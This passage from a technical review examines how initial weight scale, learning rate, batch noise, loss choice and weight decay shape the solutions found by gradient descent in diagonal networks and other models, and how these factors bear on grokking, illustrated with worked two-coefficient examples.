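A study from September 2026 separates strength from kind more cleanly than the earlier work. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, add an explicit penalty to the length of the error vector instead of its square. With that loss, the fit becomes exact as soon as the penalty's coefficient κ drops below a threshold, and from there on κ makes no difference. In the two-coefficient example, minimizing

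|β₁ + 2β₂ − 2| + κ‖β‖₂

gives zero for κ above √5 ≈ 2.24, and (0.4, 0.8) for every κ below it.

Below the threshold, only the choice of norm matters, and it can determine whether the regression succeeds or fails completely. For noiseless sparse regression with far more coefficients than examples, Kur and colleagues constructed a family of norms that blend the ℓ1 norm with the size of the largest coefficient. As the blend crosses a critical value, the error jumps from zero to the level of a model that predicts zero everywhere, even though the solution still fits the training data perfectly.

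Their main question is how much the error in the coefficients falls as the last bit of training error disappears. They worked this out for ℓr penalties, which use the norm (Σ|β_i|^r)^(1/r), when coefficients and examples grow in proportion:

| Penalty | Target | Labels | Effect of completing the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 < r < 2 | very sparse | clean or noisy | helps, and more so for r nearer 1 |
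| r = 1 | sparse, with just enough examples to recover it | clean | helps, without bound per unit of training error |
| r = 1 | sparse | noisy | hurts |
| r = 2 | any | clean | none, to first order |
| r = 2 | any | noisy | hurts |
| 1 ≤ r < 2 | Gaussian coefficients, no structure | clean or noisy | hurts |

The first row also requires many more coefficients than examples.

They then replaced the explicit penalty with initialization, training diagonal networks on 2,000 slightly noisy examples from a target with 10,000 coefficients, 2% of them nonzero. The late drop in error was larger for smaller initial weights and, at a fixed small scale, for sparser targets. In a related experiment with 4,000 coefficients, they stopped training at various points and compared each result with regression explicitly penalized by Q for the same initial scale. Over a tenfold range of initial weights, the two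 methods had nearly the same error in the coefficients whenever their training errors matched. So in these networks the initial scale sets the shape of the penalty, while its strength depends on when training stops.

The late drop measures only how much a network improved over the last stretch of training, so a network that had already improved before then would show a small drop and could still predict better. The trend should also reverse at much smaller initial weights, because these labels contained noise and, according to the theory, fitting noisy labels completely in the ℓ1 limit makes predictions worse.

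Kur and colleagues saw a similar ordering in a small transformer learning multiplication modulo 97, where a smaller output multiplier gave a larger late gain. For multipliers above 1, they adjusted the learning rate but not the weight decay, so part of this trend may come from effectively stronger decay at the smaller multipliers.

### What test error can settle

The simplicity measures disagree, and test error cannot rank the scales in general either, because the better scale depends on the target. Zhao warns against reading the term "implicit regularization" as a promise of good predictions. In the two-coefficient example, if the true coefficients are (0, 1) and new inputs have independent entries of variance 1, the expected squared error is about 0.0001 for α = 0.01 and 0.20 for α = 10. If the true coefficients are (0.4, 0.8), the errors are 0.19 and nearly zero. Both targets agree with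 the one training example, so the training data cannot be used to determine which scale is better. The same problem arises for ReLU networks with smooth and sparse targets on a sphere.

Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, worked out this dependence for a different choice of norm. They multiply the gradient by a fixed matrix P before each step, which leads linear regression to the interpolating solution with the smallest βᵀP⁻¹β. Doubling P changes only the speed. Ordinary gradient descent has P equal to the identity and minimizes the ℓ2 norm. Natural gradient descent uses the inverse covariance of the inputs as P and minimizes the average squared prediction.

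With noisy labels, natural gradient descent limited the error due to noise better than the other methods in a broad class. With clean labels, ordinary gradient descent did better when the target was spread evenly over the coefficients, but natural gradient descent did better when the target depended mostly on directions in which the inputs vary little. Experiments with small neural networks followed the same pattern.

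When labels are noisy, even a preference that suits the target can be a bad one. In *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*, Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) use "strong" for a bias that favours sparse solutions, such as the ℓ1 norm, and "weak" for the ℓ2 norm, which is a difference of kind in this report's terms. They studied a target with a single nonzero coefficient and required the model to fit noisy labels exactly.

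The ℓ1 solution recovers the signal but fits the noise with relatively few, large coefficients. The ℓ2 solution spreads the noise thinly over all the coefficients and loses the signal. With d = n² coefficients for n examples, the squared error of the ℓ1 solution falls only as 1/log n, and that of the ℓ2 solution does not fall. For an ℓp norm with p = 1.1, the error falls roughly as n^(−0.7), so ten times as much data reduces it about fivefold. At p = 1.2 the exponent is −0.4, and by p = 4/3 the upper bound on the error no longer shrinks as n grows.

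If diagonal networks behave similarly, the best α for a sparse target with noisy labels would lie between the two limits. But Q is not an ℓp norm at any α, so the theorem does not prove this.

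## How initial scale and learning rate interact

Most theory of the initial scale leaves out the learning rate, and most experiments on the learning rate keep the initial weights fixed. When both vary, larger initial weights can lead to a sharper or flatter solution depending on the learning rate, even in a model with only two weights.

### Fitting a product of two weights

Let the loss be ½(uv − 1)² and the error r = uv − 1. As in the earlier two-weight model with a target of 2, gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, while each gradient descent step multiplies it by 1 − h²r². The factor arises because a step replaces u with u − hrv and v with v − hru, and the cross terms cancel when we square both and subtract. At a solution, where uv = 1, the sharpness is

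u² + v² = √((u² − v²)² + 4),

so under gradient flow the starting point alone determines the final sharpness. The table compares this with gradient descent at h = 0.2.

| Start (u, v) | Final sharpness, gradient flow | Final sharpness, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| (2, 0) | 4.47 | 4.32 |
| (3, 0) | 9.22 | 8.38 |
| (4, 0) | 16.12 | 2.03 |

Under gradient flow, larger initial weights always give a sharper solution. Gradient descent follows the same trend for the first three starts, but from (4, 0) it ends almost as flat as from (0.5, 0). Of the four gradient flow solutions, only the one from (4, 0) has a sharpness above the stability limit of 2/h = 10.

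If low sharpness counts as regularization, a larger initial scale regularizes less for scales up to 3 but more at a scale of 4. But all eight endpoints satisfy uv = 1, so they make the same predictions.

### The catapult mechanism

These are the first steps from (4, 0), followed by the endpoint:

| Step | u | v | Error r | Loss | u² − v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 16.00 |
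| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 2.42 | 15.36 |
| 2 | 3.65 | −0.96 | −4.50 | 10.13 | 12.39 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 2.32 | 5.47 | 14.97 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 0.24 | −0.72 | −1.17 | 0.69 | −0.46 |
| 5 | 0.07 | −0.66 | −1.05 | 0.55 | −0.44 |
| End | −0.91 | −1.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.36 |

The loss rises thirtyfold in three steps because each jump across the minimum is longer than the last. The large errors also shrink u² − v². After the fourth step, the weights are in a region flat enough for h = 0.2 to be stable, and the loss then falls steadily. Lewkowycz and colleagues named this the catapult mechanism in 2020.

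It works only for a limited range of learning rates. Let s = u² + v², which at the start is close to the sharpness. One step changes s by

−4hr·uv + h²r²s.

When the error is large compared with the target, uv is close to r, and the change is about −hr²(4 − hs). Large errors therefore shrink the weights if h is below 4/s and enlarge them if h is above it. If h is below 2/s, the errors never grow, so the catapult range in this model runs from 2/s to roughly 4/s, where s is the initial value. Starting from (4, 0) gives an hs of 3.2, while starting from (4.5, 0) gives 4.05, and training diverges.

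Doubling the initial weights quadruples hs, so enlarging them at a fixed learning rate can push training into the catapult range.

### Effective initialization

A diagonal linear network contains one copy of the two-weight model for each coefficient, and its endpoints can compute different functions. Each coefficient is β_i = u_i v_i, where u_i starts at 2α and v_i starts at zero. Under gradient flow, this gives the same solutions as the earlier difference of squares with every weight starting at α. Each gradient descent step multiplies u_i² − v_i² by 1 − h²g_i², where g_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to β_i.

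Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, used this to describe the solution at any learning rate for which training reaches an exact fit. Apart from a correction discussed below, gradient descent minimizes the same function Q as gradient flow, but with α² replaced by a separate value for each coefficient:

α_i² = α²·exp(−gain_i), where gain_i = −Σ log|1 − h²g_i²| ≈ h² Σ g_i², summed over all steps.

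They call α_i the effective initialization. Large steps shrink it, so one might expect a larger learning rate to act like smaller initial weights and give sparser solutions. But the gain can differ from one coefficient to another. For small α, the penalty is approximately

Σ (log(1/α²) + gain_i)·|β_i|,

which penalizes coefficients more heavily if they had larger gradients.

In the example with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, the gradient for β₂ is always twice the gradient for β₁. With α = 0.1 and h = 0.2, the effective scales end at 0.076 for β₁ and 0.022 for β₂. The penalty per unit rises from 4.6 to 5.2 for β₁ and to 7.6 for β₂, which is the only nonzero coefficient in the sparse solution. Gradient descent ends at (0.13, 0.94), which is less sparse than the gradient flow solution of (0.10, 0.95), even though both effective scales are smaller than 0.1.

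The coefficients' relative growth rates explain this more directly. When a coefficient is growing, a gradient descent step multiplies u_i + v_i by 1 + h|g_i|, so the logarithm of u_i + v_i rises by log(1 + h|g_i|), whereas under gradient flow it rises in proportion to |g_i|. At the start of the example, the increase is log 1.4 = 0.34 for the first coefficient and log 1.8 = 0.59 for the second. The second therefore grows 1.75 times as fast as the first, compared with twice as fast under gradient flow. For very small α, β₁ falls roughly as α^0.86 instead of α, so shrinking the initial weights still leads to the sparse solution, but more slowly.

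A learning rate above 0.25 makes the sparse solution unstable. For small α and nonnegative coefficients, the sharpness at a solution is about 2β₁ + 8β₂, which equals 8 − 2β₁ along the line of solutions. At a learning rate of h = 0.3, the stability limit on sharpness, 2/h, is 6.67, so gradient descent can settle only where β₁ is at least 0.67.

### Why random batches help

Even and colleagues compared full-batch gradient descent with SGD on noiseless sparse regression, using 20 examples and 30 coefficients, three of them nonzero. A higher learning rate lowered the test loss of SGD but raised that of full-batch gradient descent.

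The difference comes from how the gain is spread over the coefficients. With random normal inputs, the full-batch gradient at the start is roughly proportional to the true coefficients. The squared gradient is therefore large only for the nonzero coefficients, which get most of the gain and the heaviest penalty. The gradient from a single example is the error times that example's input, which has random entries in every position, so the squared gradient averaged over examples is similar for all coefficients. An even gain lowers the effective scale of the whole network, which brings the solution closer to the smallest ℓ1 norm.

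SGD also has more gain in total. For learning rates low enough for their convergence proof, Even and colleagues showed that the total gain is proportional to

(h·d/b)·log(1/α)·‖β*‖₁,

where d is the number of coefficients, b is the batch size and β* is the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Single-example batches thus give n times as much gain as full batches of n examples.

Because of the factor log(1/α), the learning rate still matters when the initial weights are tiny. Weights that start smaller spend more steps near zero, where the error is still large, and gain accumulates during those steps. The gain grows at the same rate as the main penalty term, log(1/α²), so the relative penalties on different coefficients may stay unequal as α shrinks.

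### Gain and drift

Finite steps change the effective initialization, but in the exact result of Even and colleagues they also shift the starting point from which the penalty measures distance. Even and colleagues argued that this shift is negligible because it is no larger than about α². But Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) showed in *Mind the Drift* that even a shift of size α² can change which solution has the lowest penalty, because the slope of the penalty changes steeply near zero.

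They call the effect of this shift the drift. Its role is visible in the growth of a single weight. With x = h|g_i|, the logarithm rises at each step by

log(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + x³/3 − x⁴/4 + …

The first term is what gradient flow would give. The remaining even powers add up to minus half the gain for that step, and the remaining odd powers add up to half the drift. Gain slows the growth of coefficients with large gradients, and drift restores part of the lost growth. In the two-coefficient example at h = 0.2, gain alone would predict the solution (0.24, 0.88). Including drift changes the prediction to (0.13, 0.94), which is the solution gradient descent reaches.

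Whether drift helps depends on the phase of training, because drift comes from odd powers of the gradient, which change sign with it, and gain comes from even powers, which do not. Early in training, gradients tend to keep the same sign for many steps, so both gain and drift build up. At the edge of stability, successive gradients nearly reverse, so their contributions to drift cancel while gain keeps growing. Sanyal and colleagues proved bounds for both phases. Drift therefore favours sparsity most when the learning rate is large but training has not yet begun to oscillate, provided that h|g_i| < 1. In a small problem that Sanyal and colleagues solved by hand, both effects reversed when all the steps were well above this limit, so that gain favoured the sparse solution and drift the dense one.

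That problem has two training examples, with inputs (√2, 0, 1) and (0, √2, 1) and a target of 3.1 for both. The sparse solution is (0, 0, 3.1), and a denser one is (2.19, 2.19, 0). At a learning rate of h = 0.3, drift offset much of the gain and training ended near the sparse solution. At h = 0.4, training reached the edge of stability and put more weight on the first two coefficients. The stability limit alone predicts a change between these two rates, because the sparse solution has a sharpness of 6.2, which is below 2/0.3 ≈ 6.7 but above 2/0.4 = 5.

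In a larger test, with 48 examples and 768 coefficients, four of them nonzero, a calculation that included only gain predicted a much denser solution than gradient descent found. Adding drift to the calculation made the prediction correct. Drift therefore restored sparsity that gain alone would have removed, but gradient flow, which takes infinitesimal steps, still found a sparser solution than gradient descent did with large steps.

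SGD with batches of 12 also failed to recover the sparse coefficients in this test, where the learning rate was 0.35 for the first 500 epochs and 0.05 afterwards. So the advantage that Even and colleagues found for random batches may not hold at every batch size and learning rate. Sanyal and colleagues did much better with a modified update that gives less gain to coefficients with larger gradients, the opposite of what gradient descent does.

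### Noise and sparse features in larger networks

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) proposes that noise from random batches has a similar effect in deep networks. The paper shows that SGD is equivalent to full-batch gradient descent with random noise added to the training targets, with variance proportional to the loss. If the learning rate is so large that the weights keep bouncing across a valley, the loss stops falling and the noise stays strong.

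In a diagonal network, the noise in u_i is multiplied by v_i, and the noise in v_i by u_i. Random multiplications shrink a quantity even when increases and decreases of the same percentage are equally likely. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original. In general, factors of 1 + x and 1 − x multiply to 1 − x², the same kind of factor that shrinks u² − v² in the two-weight model. Coefficients that are not needed to fit the data decay towards zero, while the gradient of the loss restores the others whenever they shrink. Lowering the learning rate afterwards lets training settle at the sparse solution.

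For deeper networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the noise leaves only a few distinct features active on each input. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without momentum or data augmentation, and the test error ranged from 12% to 35% depending on the learning rate and its schedule. Training longer at the large rate lowered the final test error, even though the training loss barely changed during that time. But they also used weight decay, whose effect depends on the learning rate, so the gap in test error does not come from implicit regularization alone.

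Small initial weights can sometimes have the same effect as a large learning rate. The blog post *Implicit bias by large learning rate* (2022) describes a network with 100 hidden units learning the square of one input out of 30 from 200 examples. The network's output is Σ b_j(a_j · x)², and all the b_j start at zero, so no random initial function confounds the comparison. With full-batch gradient descent, the test error was about 0.40 at every learning rate up to 0.03. Higher rates reduced it, and the network solved the task just before training began to diverge, at about 0.096.

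Dividing the output by 100 instead brought the test error to 0.00 at a learning rate of only 0.01. The network is homogeneous of degree three, so under gradient flow this is equivalent to making all the initial weights about 4.6 times smaller. According to the post, the success of the large learning rate is fragile and depends on the initial scale and the number of hidden units.

### A trade-off between norm and sharpness

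*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues, 2026) treats small weights and low sharpness as competing preferences whose balance depends on the learning rate. Most of the experiments used fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained with full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. In each setting, runs at different learning rates started from the same initial weights and stopped at the same training loss.

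Below a critical learning rate of about 2/s_max, where s_max is the highest sharpness along the path of gradient flow, the final sharpness and the norm of the weights hardly depended on the learning rate h. Above it, the sharpness fell roughly as 2/h and the norm rose. Matveev and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer, and with several different norms. The pattern was weaker in some cases, such as wider networks on MNIST, where the norm first fell and then stayed nearly constant.

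The solutions with the smallest norm never had the lowest test error. In some settings, the test error was lowest at an intermediate learning rate and rose at higher ones. In others, it kept falling as the learning rate increased, until training diverged.

This conflict cannot arise in the two-weight model, because the sharpness at a solution equals the sum of squared weights. It appears when inputs differ in size. Matveev and colleagues analysed a diagonal network with β_i = w_i² and a single training example, where the sum of squared weights is Σβ_i and the sharpness is 4Σx_i²β_i. Among the solutions that reach a given target, the one with the smallest norm uses only the largest input, while the one with the lowest sharpness uses only the smallest input, even though this takes a larger coefficient.

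In their example, the inputs are (0.5, 3), the target is 1, and the true coefficients are (1, 1). The last column below is the expected squared error on new inputs with independent entries of variance 1, excluding the unavoidable noise.

| Solution | Coefficients | Sharpness | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm | (0, 0.33) | 12 | 1.44 |
| Best predictions | (0.86, 0.19) | 7.7 | 0.68 |
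| Lowest sharpness | (2, 0) | 2 | 2.00 |

The smallest-norm solution becomes unstable at a learning rate of about 0.17. Higher rates force training towards flatter solutions. At about 0.26, the maximum sharpness at which training is stable equals the sharpness of the solution that predicts best. Above that rate, this solution is also unstable and predictions get worse. In the simulations, training diverged long before it reached the flattest solution, so every run that converged at the edge of stability predicted better than the smallest-norm solution. This may be why some of the larger experiments showed no rise in test error at high learning rates.

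The best learning rate, like the best initial scale, depends on the true coefficients. If the true coefficients were (0, 0.33), any learning rate that made the smallest-norm solution unstable would make the estimate worse.

### Initial weights five and ten times larger

Matveev and colleagues also repeated a fully connected CIFAR-10 experiment with all initial weights multiplied by 5 or 10. In these runs, sharpness was highest at the start and fell at first, instead of rising towards the stability limit. Training was unstable and diverged at many low learning rates.

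At five times the usual initial scale, the results were broadly similar, but the final sharpness no longer followed 2/h closely. At ten times, some runs diverged even below the critical learning rate. In the runs that converged, the final norm was very large and fell as the learning rate rose, the reverse of the usual trend.

The two-weight model suggests a reason. A network with small initial weights acquires most of its final norm during training, and oscillations at the edge of stability add to it. With very large initial weights, most of the final norm is already present at initialization. Gradient flow need not remove it, but large steps can. In the example starting at (4, 0), they reduced the sum of squared weights from 16 to 2. This explanation is a conjecture, because few learning rates converged at the largest scale and Matveev and colleagues conclude only that the mechanism seems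 to differ there.

### Separating the two scales in an experiment

Changing the initial scale at a fixed learning rate also changes how close that learning rate is to the stability limit. In a homogeneous network of degree D, the initial sharpness grows with the initial scale α roughly as the tangent kernel does, in proportion to α²⁽ᴰ⁻¹⁾. For a network with three layers of weights, making the initial weights ten times larger increases the initial sharpness by a factor of about 10,000. A learning rate that was far below the stability limit can then be far above it.

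One remedy is to lower the learning rate h as the initial sharpness s rises. In the two-weight model, the starts (2, 0) with h = 0.4 and (4, 0) with h = 0.1 both have hs = 1.6. Gradient descent reaches sharpness 3.7 from the first and 15.9 from the second, so the larger start gives the sharper solution, as under gradient flow. With h = 0.2 for both starts, the order was reversed. In networks with normalization layers, the quantity to match is the effective learning rate.

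Matching the learning rates in this way is not enough, because the number of steps and the accumulated gain also change. Training at several learning rates for each initial scale, including rates low enough to approximate gradient flow, is more informative. Differences between scales at those low rates are due to initialization. For each scale, differences between low and higher rates are due to the learning rate, provided that the initial weights, batch size and final training loss stay the same. The batch size matters because gain depends on h/b. The final training loss matters because a fixed number of steps would leave some runs further from an exact fit than others.

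The experiment should centre the initial output at zero for every scale, keep the relative sizes of the layers fixed, and turn weight decay off. It also needs to measure predictions on new data, not only sharpness.

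## How the loss function and training time change the result

With the squared loss, gradient flow reaches an exact fit and stops, so the final solution still depends on the initial scale. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy or the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the output multiplied by the correct label (1 or −1) and is positive when the prediction is right. No finite margin brings this loss to zero. Once a homogeneous network classifies every training example correctly, enlarging its output always lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit. Only the direction of the weights can converge, and that direction determines every predicted class.

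Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved in 2020 that the final direction of a homogeneous network's weights is a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The initialization scale α does not appear in that problem, which seems to contradict the theorem of Chizat and colleagues that such networks are in the kernel regime when α is large.

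### Initial scale against training accuracy

*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) explains why both theorems are correct. For any fixed training time, a large enough α keeps the network in the kernel regime, but if training continues long enough, the network leaves that regime however large α is. The outcome therefore depends on how far training has reduced the loss relative to the initial scale.

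The diagonal network with input (1, 2) shows how this works. Suppose that its only example has label 1, and that it trains on the exponential loss e⁻ᵐ, which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins. The margin is m = β₁ + 2β₂. The gradient is still a multiple of the input, so the earlier formulas still hold:

β₁ = 2α² sinh(ν), β₂ = 2α² sinh(2ν).

With a squared loss and a target of 2, ν stopped at a fixed value. Now it keeps growing, so the ratio β₁/β₂ = 1/(2 cosh ν) falls from 1/2 toward zero. A ratio of 1/2 maximizes the margin for a given ℓ2 norm, and a ratio of zero maximizes it for a given ℓ1 norm. The table shows the ratio when the loss reaches each value.

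| α | Loss 10⁻² | Loss 10⁻¹⁰ | Loss 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | Loss 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

Every row eventually goes to zero, so α has no effect on the final direction. But at α = 10 the network is still close to the kernel solution when the loss is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit floating point can represent (about 10⁻⁴⁵).

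The same ratio, 0.29, appears at α = 1 with a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ and at α = 10 with a loss of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. In this example, stopping at margin m gives exactly the solution of a regression with target m, and multiplying the target by m changes the solution's direction in the same way as dividing α by √m. Since m = log(1/loss), the direction depends only on α²/log(1/loss). When α is ten times larger, log(1/loss) must therefore be a hundred times larger to give the same direction.

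Moroshko and colleagues proved a general version for diagonal networks of depth D as the initialization scale α grows. If log(1/loss) grows more slowly than αᴰ, training produces the classifier with the largest margin for its ℓ2 norm. If the two grow in proportion, training minimizes the function Q that Woodworth and colleagues found for regression, with αᴰ replaced by αᴰ/log(1/loss). If log(1/loss) grows faster, training produces the classifier with the largest margin for its ℓ1 norm.

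The last two results assume that the same examples keep the smallest margins late in training. If the set of examples changes, even a network with very large initial weights can leave the predicted path. For depth D ≥ 3, the final direction is a stationary point of the penalty Σ|β_i|^(2/D), which need not be the ℓ1 solution. In one simulation at depth three, small initial weights led to a local minimum of that penalty. If several classifiers tie for the smallest ℓ1 norm, the initial scale can also permanently affect the result by determining which of them training approaches.

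On a problem with three training examples, a two-layer network with α = 100 would have to reach a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ to begin leaving the kernel solution. With α = 1, it came close to the ℓ1 solution at a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Following training that far required dividing each gradient by the loss, because under ordinary gradient flow the loss falls only about as fast as 1/t. Theorems about the final direction are therefore of little use for understanding image classifiers at the losses they actually reach. So the theorems do not conflict with the finding of Mehta and colleagues that such networks can fit every training image and still do worse from large initial weights.

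### Logistic regression from large initial weights

The path to the final direction matters even in plain logistic regression, where the features never change. The final direction is the one with the largest margin for its ℓ2 norm, whatever the starting point. *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization* (Xiao and Jia, 2026) describes the path to that direction when the initial weights have a large size R, as they may after training on another task.

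Training has two stages. At first, every misclassified example contributes a nearly constant gradient, and correcting the errors takes a number of steps proportional to R. After that, all the gradients are small, and the example with the smallest margin contributes the most. The weights move towards that example until another one has an equally small margin, and then they change direction. As R grows, the path of the weights divided by R approaches a fixed series of straight segments.

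Xiao and Jia give an example with two training inputs, (2, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0), both with label 1. Starting from R·(−1, −0.2, 1), gradient descent takes about 0.8R/h steps to classify both correctly, where h is the learning rate. The weights then pass near R·(0.4, 0.2, 1) and turn towards their final direction, (2, 1, 0). The third weight stays at R throughout because neither training input involves it. Large initial weights leave the same kind of residue in linear regression, but here the other weights eventually grow so much that the residue becomes negligible.

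For a test input of (−0.4, 1, −0.08) with label 1, the margin starts at 0.12R, drops to −0.04R at the turn, and later becomes positive again. For large R, the test loss is near zero at the start and end but peaks at about R/25 in between. With h = 1, the peak comes after roughly 150,000 steps for R = 10. Because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the margins grow, reaching the peak for R = 100 would take about 3 × 10³⁶ steps, too many to run in practice. In tests on fixed image features, training also followed the predicted paths more closely as R increased.

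### Grokking from large initial weights

With weight decay, a network can reach the late phase in an ordinary training time. In grokking, a network starts to perform well on test data long after it has fitted its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022, in networks learning modular arithmetic tasks such as modular addition, where the network must predict the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p.

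*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to a slow move from the kernel regime to the rich regime. The researchers trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of all pairs for p = 97, with a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.0001. By one million steps, the network had fitted its training data, but its test accuracy was still near chance. By about ten million steps, test accuracy had jumped to 100%. Raising the initial scale from 1 to 100 times the standard value delayed the jump further, even though the researchers had centred the network's output at zero.

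They also proved that the jump becomes sharp when α is large and the weight decay λ is small. After the network fits the data, weight decay shrinks the weights roughly as αe^(−λt) and hardly changes their direction. As long as the weights are large, a slight turn is enough to fit the data, so the features stay fixed. The weights come down to a size of about 1 at time

t = (1/λ) log α.

For any small constant c, the network still computes the kernel solution at (1 − c) times this value, but by (1 + c) times it, the network is close to a stationary point of the problem of fitting the data with the smallest weights. The transition is therefore short compared with the wait before it. The theorem covers both the squared and the exponential loss, so the squared loss no longer preserves the effect of the initial scale when weight decay is used. The theorem assumes a smooth homogeneous network, which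 excludes ReLUs, and a stationary point need not be the best solution.

One unit of gradient-flow time is 1/h steps. In the modular addition experiment, 1/(hλ) is five million steps, so by the formula each tenfold increase in α should add about 11.5 million steps.

Lyu and colleagues found the same delay when they filled in a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. In this problem, the kernel solution sets all unknown entries to zero. With α = 10, gradient descent fitted the known entries in about ten steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million. The formula, which leaves out constant factors, gives 230,000 steps.

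The late solution can generalize better or worse than the early one, depending on the data. With 256 examples in 100,000 dimensions and labels that depended on only three coordinates, a diagonal network went from poor test accuracy to 100%, because the late ℓ1 bias suits a sparse target. On a dataset of 32 examples built to suit the early ℓ2 bias, the network quickly reached 100% training and test accuracy, but much later its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance level. This late drop is called misgrokking.

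### Grokking without weight decay

Earlier explanations of grokking relied on weight decay and a falling weight norm. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) showed that neither is necessary. In the paper, a two-layer network grokked modular addition under plain gradient descent without weight decay, while its weight norm rose.

A simpler case is a network trained on a target equal to half the square of a D-dimensional input's component along one direction. The initial kernel needs on the order of D² examples to learn such a target, whereas a network that learns features needs on the order of D. When the number of examples was between these two, the network first fitted the data partly with a linear function, which made its test loss rise. Later its features aligned with that direction and the test loss fell.

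Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. They divided the learning rate by the square of this multiplier so that the networks started learning at the same speed. Large multipliers lengthened the delay and small ones removed it, and changing the size of the initial weights produced the same trend. Smaller multipliers also removed grokking on MNIST and in a one-layer transformer. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, derive a similar rule from linear networks, in which the size of the initial weights relative to the target determines the regime.

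In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues' polynomial task is a regression, so the two papers seem to disagree. The disagreement probably comes from different definitions of fitting the data. At an exact fit, the gradient of the squared loss is zero, so without weight decay the weights stop changing and the test loss cannot fall further. In Kumar and colleagues' runs, the training loss was low when the test loss began to fall, but it must still have been above zero. Kur and colleagues study the same kind of late improvement, in the last stretch before an exact fit.

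### Shrinking the weights after the fit

Boursier and colleagues proved that gradient flow on a smooth loss with a small weight decay λ also follows a two-phase path, even without large initial weights. In the first phase, weight decay has almost no effect, and the weights go to the solution they would have reached without it. After a time of order 1/λ, weight decay begins to move them noticeably. The loss gradient immediately corrects any movement that would worsen the fit, so the weights move along the set of solutions in the direction that reduces their norm fastest.

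The regression from the first section, x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, makes both phases visible. From (10, 10), gradient flow quickly reaches (4.2, −1.6). With a small λ, it then follows

(0.2, 0.4) + (4, −2)·e^(−λt).

For λ = 0.001, the weights are at about (1.67, −0.34) at time 1,000 and (0.23, 0.39) at time 5,000. The effect of the starting point disappears, and the weights approach the solution with the smallest norm. If that solution predicts better, the result looks like grokking, although a linear regression has no features to learn.

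In a larger test, Boursier and colleagues trained a model to fill in a 20 × 20 matrix of rank three from half its entries, with λ = 0.001. The model fitted the known entries by time 1. At about time 100, all but three singular values began to shrink towards zero, and by about time 10,000 the model had recovered the matrix.

The theorem covers only optimization, so it guarantees a smaller norm but not better predictions. It does not apply to classification losses, under which the weights never converge to a finite solution, or to ReLU networks, though one ReLU network behaved similarly in a test.

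### What sets the length of the delay

A theory from September 2026 adds a reason why features can keep changing after the fit. Weight decay prevents the fit from being exact, and Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, argue that the remaining error drives the late learning. For a homogeneous network of degree D trained with the squared loss and a fixed tangent kernel, they proved that the fraction of the target left unfitted along a kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue Λ is

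Dλ/(Λ + Dλ).

With D = 2 and λ = 0.001, the relative error is 0.2% for an eigenvalue of 1 and 50% for an eigenvalue of 0.002. Most of the relative error is therefore in directions that the current features represent poorly.

In a real network the kernel can change, and this error pushes it to grow in the neglected directions. Pracher and colleagues reduced the process to one direction that matters for the task. In modular addition, such directions are periodic waves. If y is the size of the target along that direction, and c measures how strongly the error feeds back into the kernel, then

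dΛ/dt = 2λ(cy/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ).

When λ is small, it mainly sets the speed of this equation, so Λ changes over a time of order 1/λ, or 1/(hλ) steps. The same product of learning rate and weight decay, hλ, appears in Das and colleagues' timescale for the initial scale to lose its influence. Test accuracy can jump suddenly even though Λ grows smoothly, because many test examples may go from wrong to right at about the same time.

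An experiment tested the prediction by training two-layer ReLU networks on addition modulo 23, using an 84 by 90 grid of learning rates h and weight decays λ. Among networks that eventually reached 90% test accuracy, the number of steps before test accuracy first reached 10% was roughly proportional to 1/(hλ), so doubling both settings made the improvement begin about four times sooner. When hλ was too small, the networks were still only memorizing the training data after 24,000 steps. Too much weight decay prevented them from generalizing or even from fitting the training data. A 42 by 45 grid of one-block transformers showed the same scaling, although transformers are not homogeneous.

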